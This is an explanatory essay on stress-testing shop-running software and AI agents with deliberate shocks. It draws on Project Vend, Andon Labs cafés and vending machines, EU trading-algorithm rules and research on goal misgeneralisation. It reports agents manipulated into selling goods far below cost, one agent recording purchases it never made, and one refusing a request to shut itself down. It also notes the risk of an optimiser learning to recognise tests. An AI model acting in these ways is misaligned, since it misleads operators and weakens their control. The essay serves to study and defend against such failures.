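In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which loss-making weeks became rare.

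It is hard to say why the shop did better. Anthropic had switched to newer models, rewritten the instructions, and added a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. It had also added a second agent as chief executive and a third to run merchandise. Meanwhile, the staff had grown tired of pressing for discounts, so the shop faced fewer shocks and also had better defences against them. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a rule that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. That is plausible, but testing it would require switching the rule on and off while keeping everything else the same.

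The chief-executive agent shows how a single measure can mislead. After Anthropic introduced it, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. On a £30 kettle, a 10% discount costs the shop £3, while refunding a customer who keeps the kettle costs £30, as much as ten such discounts. Anthropic suspects that the business may have started making money despite the chief executive.

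Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of technology companies. In one case, customers were asking for refunds that Andon Labs' staff had to pay by hand, and the staff didn't respond for about half an hour. The agent in charge, running on Claude Sonnet 4, repeatedly declared a "nuclear payment" apocalypse in its reasoning and created many useless notes and tasks. This was a clear over-reaction, since a sensible manager would have sent one reminder, told the customers about the delay and waited. A tester who recorded only orders and prices would have missed it.

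To increase sales, an agent offered everything for $1 during a happy hour and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. When someone questioned the finances, it estimated that it had promised goods costing $493,345 in return for $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance, then cancelled orders. The loss never occurred because a person had to approve every purchase. The same check stopped an order for MacBooks that the agent had agreed to sell for $5 each to someone impersonating an Andon Labs employee.

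Besides its San Francisco shop, Andon Labs now has a café in Stockholm. The café's agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, the agent ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches, according to the company's account quoted in Willison (2026). Canned tomatoes keep longer, but smaller, more frequent orders of fresh ones would have reduced waste without making the sandwiches worse.

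Luna, an AI agent managing a shop in San Francisco, kept buying candles. It also ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the shop's bathroom, then misclassified them as merchandise and put them on sale, according to SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026). Misclassifying the covers was a data fault that the agent created itself. The reason for the candle orders is less clear. Luna may have failed to account for candles already on order, as some Beer Game players do with beer, or it may have predicted that candles would sell.

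Another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, ran into trouble while buying supplies for a conference, when about 25 journalists at Fortune sent it dozens of requests at once. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then hurriedly ordered everything the night before. The goods arrived just in time, so a test that checked only for late deliveries would have missed these errors.

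These stories are useful for thinking up tests, but they can't show how often agents fail, because strange mistakes get more attention than routine successes. The café's baristas, for example, displayed Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf called the Hall of Shame. There was also no otherwise identical café with different tomatoes for comparison, and people intervened regularly.

Financial results don't settle the question either. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes an agent that negotiated supplier contracts, hired staff and managed purchasing. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that on many days the language model cost as much to run as the café took in. In San Francisco, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 after about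 five months, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). But Observer gives the rent as $7,500 a month. If rent comes out of that balance, it would account for about $37,500 of the $40,000 drop, which even an agent that handled every shock perfectly might have lost.

### The method of chaos engineering

*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri et al., 2016) describes how Netflix deliberately causes failures in its video service while customers are using it. The engineers choose a measure of normal behaviour, such as the number of customers who start a video each second, which follows a regular daily pattern. They predict that a given failure won't change this number. Then they cause the failure, perhaps by shutting down servers or delaying messages between them, and compare the affected customers with a control group.

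Basiri and colleagues argue for running these experiments on the live service because no test environment reproduces everything about it, and for repeating them automatically because the software keeps changing. Netflix's engineers later adopted an explicit principle of limiting how many customers an experiment affects, and built a platform that automatically stops an experiment if it does too much harm.

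Someone testing an optimiser should predict the reference response, which often includes a change. For Netflix, the right prediction in every experiment is "no change", because it wants its customers to notice nothing.

The automatic stop needs to change too. When a server fails, the number of videos started drops within seconds, but when the buyer mistakenly orders 1,160 kettles, the shop's sales and margin look normal for days. A stop triggered by falling profit would come after the supplier had sent the kettles, so the stop has to act on the order itself, before the supplier receives it.

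The off switch also has to work without the optimiser's help. One of the Fortune journalists asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, and it refused. That may have been the right answer to someone without the authority to ask, but it shows why the switch should be in the payment and ordering systems, outside the agent.

### From a shadow run to a live test

A careful tester introduces the danger gradually. The table shows one way to do this for a shop with several thousand products.

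| Stage | What the tested optimiser controls | Failure rate ruled out if nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Nothing | Depends on the number of runs |
| Small live test | Orders and prices for 20 products | Above about 14% |
| Larger live test | Orders and prices for 200 products | Above about 1.5% |

The last column is based on a 5% chance of error and on the assumption that each product is an independent trial. That assumption is generous because one policy manages all the products.

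In a shadow run, a copy of the optimiser receives the shop's live data with the shock added, and the test software records its actions without carrying them out. A second copy receives the same data without the shock. According to Lichtenberg, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson thinks companies should let an AI run a shadow copy of the whole business to find out where it fails. For an agent, the software must also hold back emails and phone calls, since a supplier who receives an urgent message may start loading a lorry.

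A shadow run, like a replay of old records, fairly tests only the first decision. Suppose the copy calculates that the shelf is empty and orders 300 extra kettles on Monday. The software blocks the order, so Tuesday's records show no extra kettles on the way, and the copy orders them again. By Friday it has ordered 1,500, although in a live shop it might have ordered once and stopped. The tester can either judge Monday's order alone or add the blocked orders to the copy's stock record, which turns the shadow run into a small simulation.

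The tester then moves to a few real products, chosen at random, with similar products as controls. The controls shouldn't be close substitutes for the tested products. If the shop hides one kettle and 45% of its 100 daily customers buy another instead, as in the survey of shoppers described earlier, daily sales of the other kettle rise from 100 to 145. Using that other kettle as the control would make the loss look like 145 kettles a day when it is really 100. The two groups also shouldn't compete for the same cash or advertising budget. Testing whole branches of a shop avoids many of these problems, but there are fewer branches than products.

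Limits on spending and prices keep a bad response affordable, but they must leave room for the right one. If a real stock-out calls for 159 kettles, a limit of 120 per order would force the sensible buyer and the panicking buyer to place the same order. A limit of 200 per order would leave room for the 159, but a buyer could still order 200 every evening and spend £36,000 in ten days. A second limit of 1,300 kettles over ten days would prevent that and still allow the reference response of 1,059.

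The test software should record the optimiser's order before the limit reduces it. An order for 1,160 kettles is a serious failure, even if the limit cuts it to 200 and the shop receives a harmless delivery. If the optimiser receives feedback that its order was reduced, the test conditions for its next decision are slightly different.

Before starting, the tester should know how to undo each action. The shop can restore old prices and bids in seconds, but it can withdraw a purchase order only if the supplier agrees. Holding test orders for an hour before sending them gives staff time to review them. Each injected record should also expire automatically, for example after two hours, so that the shop returns to normal even if the test software crashes.

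### When the optimiser learns from the test

A server that restarts after a chaos experiment usually behaves as it did before, but an optimiser that learns from its records may behave differently after a test, because those records now include data from the test.

Suppose the kettle buyer forecasts demand by exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.1. Its forecast is 100 a day until a tester injects a false record of zero sales, which drops it to 90. The tester deletes the false record the next morning, but the forecast stays at 90 because the buyer stores only the forecast and doesn't recalculate it from old sales. If the shop then sells 100 kettles a day, the forecast will still be about five too low a week later.

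The tester can fix this by saving a copy of the buyer before the test. Afterwards, the tester restores the copy, with its forecast of 100, and reruns the real sales records through it. Every injected record needs a tag so that the software can leave it out. The tags should be in a separate file that the optimiser can't read, because it could use them to learn to recognise a test.

Besides tagging the false records, the tester has to trace which decisions used them and which later sales depended on those decisions. While the forecast was 90, the buyer's stock target was 540 instead of 600, so it ordered 40 kettles that evening instead of 100. The delivery is therefore 60 kettles short, and the shop sells out. The low sales that day are real and carry no tag, but the test caused them. If the restored buyer learns from them as if they showed true demand, the false zero will still lower its forecast.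 Google's exclusions require similar care with dates, because a fault on one day can spoil the record of a click from several days before.

Some effects of a test can't be undone even if the shop traces them all. If the optimiser raised its price during the test, the shop will never know how many kettles it would have sold that day at the ordinary price. Customers who found the shelf empty may have switched to a rival. The supplier may have its own forecasting software that trains on the shop's strange order, and the shop can't remove that order from the supplier's training data.

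A language-model agent's underlying model usually stays the same while the agent is in use, but the agent may keep notes, as Andon Labs' agents do. If a test injects a delivery failure, the agent might write that the supplier is unreliable and avoid it for months. Restoring the notes from before the test would remove the false lesson, but also anything true the agent had learned since.

Switching learning off during the test would be simpler and would protect the system, but the tester could not then find out how the optimiser adapts over several weeks, which may be the purpose of the test. One compromise is to let a copy learn during the test and then delete it, while the original keeps managing all the other products.

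Deleting every unusual day from the data would leave an optimiser poorly prepared for the next real shock, and Google warns that frequent or prolonged exclusions can harm bidding. Jay Schuren, a data scientist whom Kahn interviewed in March 2020, said that keeping data from a real crisis might prepare software for another one, or might teach it that panic buying was normal. The software then wouldn't expect people who had stockpiled months of toilet paper to soon stop buying any. Schuren suggested keeping a second, less efficient but sturdier model for extreme events.

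### Customers, suppliers and attackers

The customers in a live test haven't agreed to take part. If a tester marks the kettle as out of stock for two hours, the shop loses about £100 in margin and some people buy their kettles elsewhere, which is tolerable. Doing the same to baby formula or medicine would be wrong however much the tester learned. Price tests raise a similar problem, since someone who pays £34 because of a false record has paid £4 too much. The shop should refund the difference and honour any price the test made too low.

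Suppliers can lose more than customers do. A factory that receives a sudden order for 1,000 kettles may hire staff before the shop cancels. The tester can warn the supplier in advance, since only the optimiser needs to be surprised. Employees also need protection. Lichtenberg reports that the two people who work in Luna's shop have contracts with Andon Labs itself and guaranteed pay, so the agent's bad decisions don't threaten their wages.

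Many injected shocks resemble real attacks. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists one called denial of inventory, in which bots put goods in their baskets and never pay. Suppose the kettle shop reserves goods in a basket for 15 minutes and allows ten kettles per basket. Thirty baskets can hold all 300 kettles, and renewing them takes 120 basket requests an hour. Real customers find the kettle out of stock, although all 300 are still in the warehouse.

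When bots hold all the kettles in their baskets, the stock available for sale is zero and sales stop, as in a real stock-out. A buyer that relies on those figures would order more kettles, which the bots could then hold as well. High reservations with almost no payments are evidence that this is not a real stock-out. The right response is to order nothing extra, shorten the reservations and block the bots.

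A tester can safely imitate this attack on one product, but the security staff need to know about it. Otherwise they may spend hours responding to the test, or dismiss a real attack as another test. The tags that mark the shop's test traffic also need protection, because attackers who learned how they work could tag their own traffic and the software would ignore it. The test should also include a real surge in customers, since defences tuned only on attacks may lead the shop to mistake customers for attackers, as Ocado did.

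### Rules that require tests of trading software

Shops can choose whether to run such tests, but investment firms that trade by algorithm in the European Union must run them. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, sets out what these firms must do before they use a trading algorithm and every year afterwards.

Before deployment, a firm must test the algorithm in an environment separate from its live systems to check that it doesn't behave in unintended ways, doesn't contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working effectively in stressed markets. Before the algorithm goes live, the firm must also set limits on the number of instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it takes and the number of markets it uses. A launch within these limits is similar to the small live test of 20 products described above.

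Firms also need controls that work at all times. These must block orders outside set price ranges or above a maximum size, and a kill function must be able to cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders at once. Monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Every year the firm must assess and validate its systems. As part of that review, it must stress-test them with at least twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the past six months, and at least twice its highest trading volume in that period. Unlike a chaos experiment, these stress tests must not affect the live systems.

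The numerical tests measure capacity. If the kettle shop's busiest day in six months brought 130 orders, they would check that the software could process 260 in a day. The buyer that misreads 130 sales as 1,300 would pass, because a bad order takes no longer to calculate than a good one. The limit on order size would probably stop that order from reaching the supplier, but no such limit would catch a buyer that ordered 100 kettles after a stock-out when it should have ordered 159.

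The requirements on unintended behaviour and stressed markets come closer to testing decisions, but the regulation has no reference response. It also doesn't specify which market shocks to simulate or how far an algorithm's decisions may fall short of the best available ones. Each firm largely decides for itself what counts as unintended behaviour. This makes sense for a rule meant to protect the market, since a firm that trades badly but in an orderly way mostly loses its own money. A shop owner who borrowed the European rules would get good limits and a working off switch, but would still have to write the test of the buyer's judgement.

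## What does a response reveal about the objective?

Suppose returns at the kettle shop jump to 40%, and the advertising software keeps buying visits at the old price. The reference response is to cut the bids, so the tester records neglect. The owner then has to decide what to repair. If the software's score counts gross sales, it needs a new score, but a new score will make no difference if the software has no record of the returns.

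### Why adaptation is evidence of a goal

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the argument for inferring a goal from a response. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This covers anything with a goal, not only software built on a language model. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so blocking water isn't its goal. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price.

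Their main example is a mouse on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Choosing right therefore wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left wins it with probability 0.3. A mouse that is after the cheese and one that turns right out of habit will both choose right, so nobody can tell them apart. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mice have time to learn this, the first will switch to the left and the second won't.

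A jump in product returns can help show whether a shop's bidding software maximises profit or gross sales, because it gives the software a reason to cut its bids only if the objective is profit.

We can infer a system's objective from its response only if the system had a chance to adapt. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes an agent can take into account when it chooses its policy from changes that happen afterwards without its knowledge. If returns jump for one afternoon but the software updates its bids weekly, the bids will stay the same whatever the software maximises.

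This condition also excludes many simple systems. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would keep switching it on in cold weather. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most learned policies the same way, because a policy usually stops changing when training ends.

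If bidding software retrains every night, the tester should run the shop at a 40% return rate for several weeks to see whether retraining lowers the bids. If a fixed ordering rule ignores returns, that is evidence of what its programmers intended or overlooked, and reading the code would be quicker than running a shock test.

### Which shock exposes which omission

A shock can expose an omission only if the incomplete score and the complete one rank different actions highest. When visits halve, the most profitable price stays at £30, and the price that maximises gross sales also stays the same. A steady price during a traffic drop is therefore no evidence of whether the pricing software maximises profit or gross sales. The table lists shocks that can be more informative.

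| Shock | Suspicious response | What the score may omit |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of kettles come back | Bids and orders stay the same | Refunds, handling and scrapped goods, if the score counts gross sales |
| Kettles run out | The shop keeps paying for adverts | Sales, if the score counts clicks |
| The supplier's price rises from £18 to £32 | The shop keeps selling at £30 | The cost of goods |
| Storage rises from £1 to £12 a night | Daily stock stays at 114 instead of falling to 100 | The cost of storage |
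| Deliveries to customers slow to three weeks | The website keeps promising kettles by tomorrow | Late deliveries, if the score counts orders as customers place them |
| Visits double with 50 kettles left | The price jumps to £150 | Customers' goodwill |
| The conversion tag misses half the sales | Bids halve | Probably nothing, because the software failed to check its records |

The £150 kettle is an over-reaction, so an item missing from the score can cause too much change as well as too little. The broken tag is a poor test of the objective because it can cause mistakes even in software whose score is perfect.

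A single shock is rarely enough to identify the score an optimiser is using. Suppose the advertising software subtracts the cost of adverts from one of three things: the value of clicks, gross sales, or profit after returns. If it keeps bidding when returns reach 40%, it could be using either of the first two. Running out of kettles would separate these, because clicks would continue but sales would stop. Two shocks are enough here because there are only three candidates. A score that counts orders would respond to both shocks in the same way as one that counts gross sales, so separating them would take a third shock, such as customers suddenly buying kettles in pairs.

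### What a robust agent must have learned

If a few shocks can narrow down the possible scores, many might reveal much more. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent that does well under enough different changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. A causal model describes what causes what, so an agent can use it to predict the effects of a change, which it couldn't do from correlations alone.

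"Doing well" means having a low regret, as defined earlier. After each change, the agent's policy must satisfy

expected score of the agent's policy ≥ expected score of the best policy − δ,

where δ is a small number. The agent learns what has changed but can't retrain. The changes must include every way of setting or shifting any one variable without reference to the others, and every random mixture of these.

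The theorem has further conditions. The agent's decision must not influence the environment, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. At least one possible change in the environment must alter the best decision. The list of variables has to include every common cause of the others, and whoever studies the agent must know its score. Even then, there are rare exceptions in which the numbers happen to cancel out.

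A shop that sells strawberries illustrates the idea of the proof. Each morning, its agent decides whether to buy one box. The box earns £3 if it sells and loses £2 if it rots, so buying pays when the chance of a sale is above 40%. A tester wants to find out what chance of a sale the agent expects on a rainy day. The tester announces that a random draw will decide tomorrow's conditions. With probability m it will rain, and otherwise the road will be closed and nobody will come. The agent should buy if

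m × (chance of a sale in the rain) > 0.4.

The tester raises m gradually, and the agent starts buying at m = 0.5. The agent must therefore put the chance of a sale in the rain at 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

In their proof, Richens and Everitt extend this method to the whole environment. They search for the mixtures at which the best decision switches and use them to calculate how each variable depends on the others, including variables the agent can't observe. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the switching points are slightly wrong. The errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect.

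The tester can use this method to work out what the agent has learned about the world, but only because they already know how the agent is scored. Suppose the strawberry agent's score counts a rotten box as a loss of £1 instead of £2. It should then buy when the chance of a sale is above 25%, and the same switch at m = 0.5 would mean that it estimates the chance of a sale in the rain to be 0.5. A tester who doesn't know how the agent is scored can't tell whether it is optimistic about sales or gives too little weight to waste.

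An agent with a good causal model can also have a bad objective. Richens and Everitt prove a converse result, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy for any score that depends on the variables in the model. An agent that adapts very well to every shock could therefore be using its causal model to maximise gross sales.

### Why a few shocks are not enough

The theorem requires low regret under an infinite set of changes, whereas a shop might test five. It also assumes that decisions don't influence the environment, but a shop's order today affects its stock tomorrow. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to such cases, but they don't prove it. It matters less that testers usually don't announce a shock, because coping with an unannounced change is harder. An agent that did so across the full range would also meet the theorem's requirement.

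A fixed rule can pass a single test without any model of the shop. Suppose an ordering rule halves its stock target from 600 to 300 whenever recorded sales stay below 75 for four days in a row. When visits halve permanently, the rule orders 50 kettles a day for three days, none for six days, and then 50 a day. These orders match the reference response in the written test described earlier. The rule also passes a test with a broken visit counter, because it never uses the visit count.

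The rule fails when the shop runs out of kettles for four days. Recorded sales drop to zero, so the rule cuts its target to 300, although 100 people a day still want a kettle. That target supports only 50 sales a day, so recorded sales never rise back above 75, and the shop loses £600 of margin a day for as long as it uses the rule.

Learned policies can hide the same weakness. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on ordinary data. For example, one kettle forecast might multiply visits by 0.02, while another averages the last seven days of orders. Both forecast about 100 on ordinary days, so training on those days gives no reason to prefer either one. After three days without stock, the first still forecasts 100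 and the second forecasts 57. If the visit counter breaks and misses half the visits, the first forecasts 50 and the second forecasts 100.

In such cases, an arbitrary detail may decide which model the shop gets. D'Amour and colleagues trained systems for images, language and medical records several times, varying only details such as the random seed. In every application they studied, the versions did equally well on ordinary tests but differed on stress tests.

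They contrast this with failures that every copy would share. One system for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so any copy trained to be as accurate as possible would have learned to use them.

The owner of the kettle shop can use this contrast to look for the cause of neglect. Suppose the owner trains ten copies of the bidding software with different seeds, and returns then jump to 40%. If four copies cut their bids and six don't, the score can't be the whole explanation, because all ten were trained on the same score. If none cut their bids, the cause is probably something they share, such as the score, the training data or a missing returns report. A shop that rents a language model can't run this test, because it can't retrain the model from a new seed.

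### A correct score and the wrong goal

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct score, as Rohin Shah and colleagues emphasised in 2022. This problem is called goal misgeneralisation. In an experiment that year, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent tended to ignore it and run to the end. It still played skilfully, so the problem wasn't a general loss of competence.

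The same could happen to bidding software trained on several years of data in which 5% of kettles were returned. Even if the software is scored on profit after returns, every sale in that data is worth about £10.20, so a policy of maximising sales scores as well as one of maximising profit. When returns jump to 40%, software that has learned to maximise sales keeps bidding, just as it would if it had been scored on gross sales.

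The owner can tell these cases apart by checking the score during the shock. Once the returns arrive, a correct score turns negative, while a score based on gross sales doesn't change. If the score is correct, the owner should keep it and retrain the software on data in which return rates vary.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, put a number on how strongly behaviour points to a particular goal. Their measure takes the best prediction of a system's actions that assumes it is pursuing the goal, at whatever level of skill fits best, and calculates how much better this is than random guessing. Suppose a mouse can go towards some cheese or away from it, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The measure is then

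0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible value for a choice between two actions.

In the kettle shop example, adding a shock separates the two goals' scores. Suppose the software decides each day whether to buy adverts, and buys them on 80% of days whatever the return rate. On ordinary days, buying adverts raises both gross sales and profit, so each goal scores 0.19. Now include an equal number of days with a 40% return rate. Buying adverts still raises gross sales on those days, so that goal's score stays at 0.19. But it lowers profit, so the software makes the more profitable choice on only half of all days. The score for profit falls to zero, assuming that a wrong decision loses the same amount of profit on both kinds of day.

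The measure can only detect goals defined on variables that the tester thought to include. It can also point to a goal that is narrower than the real one. In one of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, a simulated agent could succeed by reaching any of several squares, and the best policy was to head for the nearest ones. The agent's behaviour therefore also fitted the narrower goal of reaching only those squares. The researchers suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from ones that merely correlate with them, but they leave this to future work.

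### The same goal with different beliefs

Two systems with the same goal and the same past behaviour can respond to a shock in opposite ways. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show this with a medical system that chooses between two treatments. Under ordinary conditions, 40% of patients have a good outcome with the first treatment and 60% with the second. The system predicts these results correctly and chooses treatments to maximise good outcomes.

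Some patients then start taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that the system might have learned. Both fit all the ordinary data exactly, including the data on blood pressure. With the extra drug, they predict different results:

| | Good outcomes with the first treatment | Good outcomes with the second treatment |
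|---|---|---|
| First causal model | 20% | 80% |
| Second causal model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model would choose the second treatment, but it would switch to the first treatment if it had the second model instead. A tester who knew only about the switch might conclude that the system had stopped pursuing good outcomes, although its goal had not changed.

Bellot and colleagues also work out when ordinary data are enough to predict the choice. In this example, the tester can be certain that the system will prefer the second treatment only if

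P(that blood pressure and a good outcome, with the second treatment) + P(that blood pressure and a bad outcome, with the first) > 1.

The two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, so the condition fails. The condition is easier to satisfy if most patients had that blood pressure anyway. For a shock that has never happened before, such as a shop's visits halving for the first time, both probabilities are zero, and ordinary data can't rule out either choice. A shock test would show what the shop's software does when visits halve, but the tester would still need to separate the software's predictions from its objective.

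### Four explanations of neglect

When an agent keeps buying adverts at a 40% return rate, there are at least four possible explanations. The tester can check each by changing one thing and repeating the shock.

| Explanation | Follow-up test | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had no record of the returns. | Add the return rate to its daily report. | It cuts its bids. |
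| It had the record but didn't work out what it meant. | Ask it to forecast the true profit on today's sales. | It forecasts a profit, when the shop is losing £240 a day. |
| It couldn't act. | Let it pause adverts and withdraw a batch. | It uses the new controls. |
| Its score didn't include returns. | State that the score is profit after refunds, goods and handling. | It cuts its bids. |

Before the first test, the tester should read the agent's log. If the agent opened a report that morning showing a 40% return rate, it already had that information. If it didn't, adding the figure to the daily report supplies it but also suggests that returns are important. The tester can control for this by giving another copy of the agent an irrelevant new figure, such as the average weight of a parcel. If that copy also cuts its bids, the agent may be reacting to any change in its report.

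Asking an agent for a forecast can change its next decision, because an agent that has just predicted a loss may act to avoid it. The tester should therefore ask a copy of the agent instead, then delete the copy. A wrong forecast is strong evidence of a misunderstanding, but a correct one is weaker evidence of understanding, since the agent might not have made the calculation until someone asked.

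A limit on how an agent can use a control can be harder to notice than a missing control. Suppose an agent's advertising tool can lower bids by at most 5% a day. Halving a bid would then take two weeks, so the agent would appear to neglect the returns for most of a short test even if it did everything it could. The tester should check both which changes the agent requested and which took effect.

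The tester should switch the stated objective and then switch it back. If bids fall when the instructions specify profit and recover when they specify gross sales, the agent is following its instructions, and the owner can fix the problem by rewriting them. If bids stay the same under both, something other than the instructions is the cause. With a learned policy that has no written instructions, changing the score has no effect until the software retrains.

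Running the four tests separately can miss a combination of causes. Suppose the agent has no record of returns and its score doesn't include them. Adding the return rate to the report doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because returns don't affect the score. Adding returns to the score doesn't change it either, because the agent still doesn't know that returns have jumped. The tester would wrongly reject both explanations.

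It is better to start with all four changes in place. If the agent responds correctly, the tester removes one change at a time and sees which removals bring the neglect back. With 30 pairs of runs for each of the five versions, this takes 150 pairs. If the agent still doesn't respond with all four in place, the explanation isn't among the four, or one of the changes didn't work as intended.

### Wrong objective or weak calculation?

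InventoryBench, the set of ordering tests from *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, includes a version of the fourth test. The model's instructions are to maximise the profit on units sold minus the cost of storing unsold units, and they include both figures. The paper varied these figures so that a missed sale cost 1, 4 or 19 times as much as storing a unit for one period, which corresponds to critical fractiles of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95. The share of periods that end with stock left over should rise with the fractile, but it rose much less for Gemini working alone than for the standard rule. The table also includes four other buyers.

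| Buyer | Fractile 0.50 | Fractile 0.80 | Fractile 0.95 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 0.470 | 0.527 | 0.597 | 0.127 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 0.736 | 0.752 | 0.764 | 0.028 |
| Gemini with the rule's advice | 0.672 | 0.712 | 0.741 | 0.069 |
| Gemini forecasts, rule orders | 0.586 | 0.643 | 0.691 | 0.105 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast alone | 0.747 | 0.796 | 0.825 | 0.078 |
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 0.544 | 0.546 | 0.581 | 0.037 |

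Testing at only one fractile would have been misleading. Grok's share is almost exactly on target at a fractile of 0.80 (0.796), and GPT-5 Mini's is close at 0.50, but neither model's share moves nearly far enough when the costs change.

However, a small rise doesn't prove that a buyer has the wrong objective. We know the standard rule has the right objective because its formula uses the critical fractile, yet its share rises by only 0.127 when the fractile rises by 0.45. Its rise is small partly because of the delivery delays mentioned earlier, which affect the models too.

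Tests with steady demand and immediate delivery avoid most of these complications. The researchers publish the demand distributions for these tests, so we can calculate the average score to expect from different buyers. The table below compares Gemini with two hypothetical buyers that know the distributions. One chooses the best stock for the stated costs. The other ignores the costs and stocks enough to meet demand in 90% of periods, which would be right if a missed sale cost nine times as much as storage. Each of Gemini's scores is an average of eight tests.

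| Cost of a missed sale compared with storage | Best buyer | Buyer that ignores costs | Gemini alone | Gemini with the rule's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.778 | 0.622 | 0.619 | 0.727 |
| 4 times | 0.905 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.900 |
| 19 times | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.971 |

Gemini's scores are close to those of the buyer that ignores costs. This doesn't prove that Gemini ignored costs too, because bad forecasts would also lower its scores. But its forecasts seem to have been good. When costs were equal and the standard rule turned Gemini's forecasts into orders, the score was 0.765, almost as high as the best buyer's.

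Gemini may have the wrong objective and treat an empty shelf as worse than its instructions specify. Or it may pursue the stated objective but be unable to calculate how much stock the costs justify, so it keeps a comfortable reserve instead. Both possibilities explain why the scores improve when the standard rule places the orders, because the rule replaces both Gemini's objective and its arithmetic.

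The results with advice are more helpful because the rule did the calculation but Gemini still made the final decision. A buyer that wanted full shelves regardless of cost would have rejected advice to hold less stock. With equal costs, Gemini followed enough of the advice to raise its score from 0.619 to 0.727, about two thirds of the way to the best buyer's score. This suggests that weak calculation caused most of the loss in these tests.

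The evidence across all the tests is less clear. Gemini's share rose by 0.069 with advice and 0.028 without it, but even the larger rise was only about half the rule's. However, the model had instructions to overrule the advice if demand had shifted or orders had gone missing. Orders did go missing in a third of the tests, so some of the extra stock was justified. GPT-5 Mini's share rose by 0.042 with advice and 0.037 without it. The researchers think this model tended to ignore the advice, which fits either explanation.

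A tester could separate the two explanations by removing the calculation. Suppose demand averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 25, each sale earns £1, and storing a leftover unit costs £1. The tester tells the model that a stock of 100 would earn an average of £80 per period and a stock of 132 would earn £66, then asks it to choose. A better way to calculate would help if the model picks 100 here but stocks about 132 when it has to work out the amount itself, but not if it picks 132 even when told both profits.
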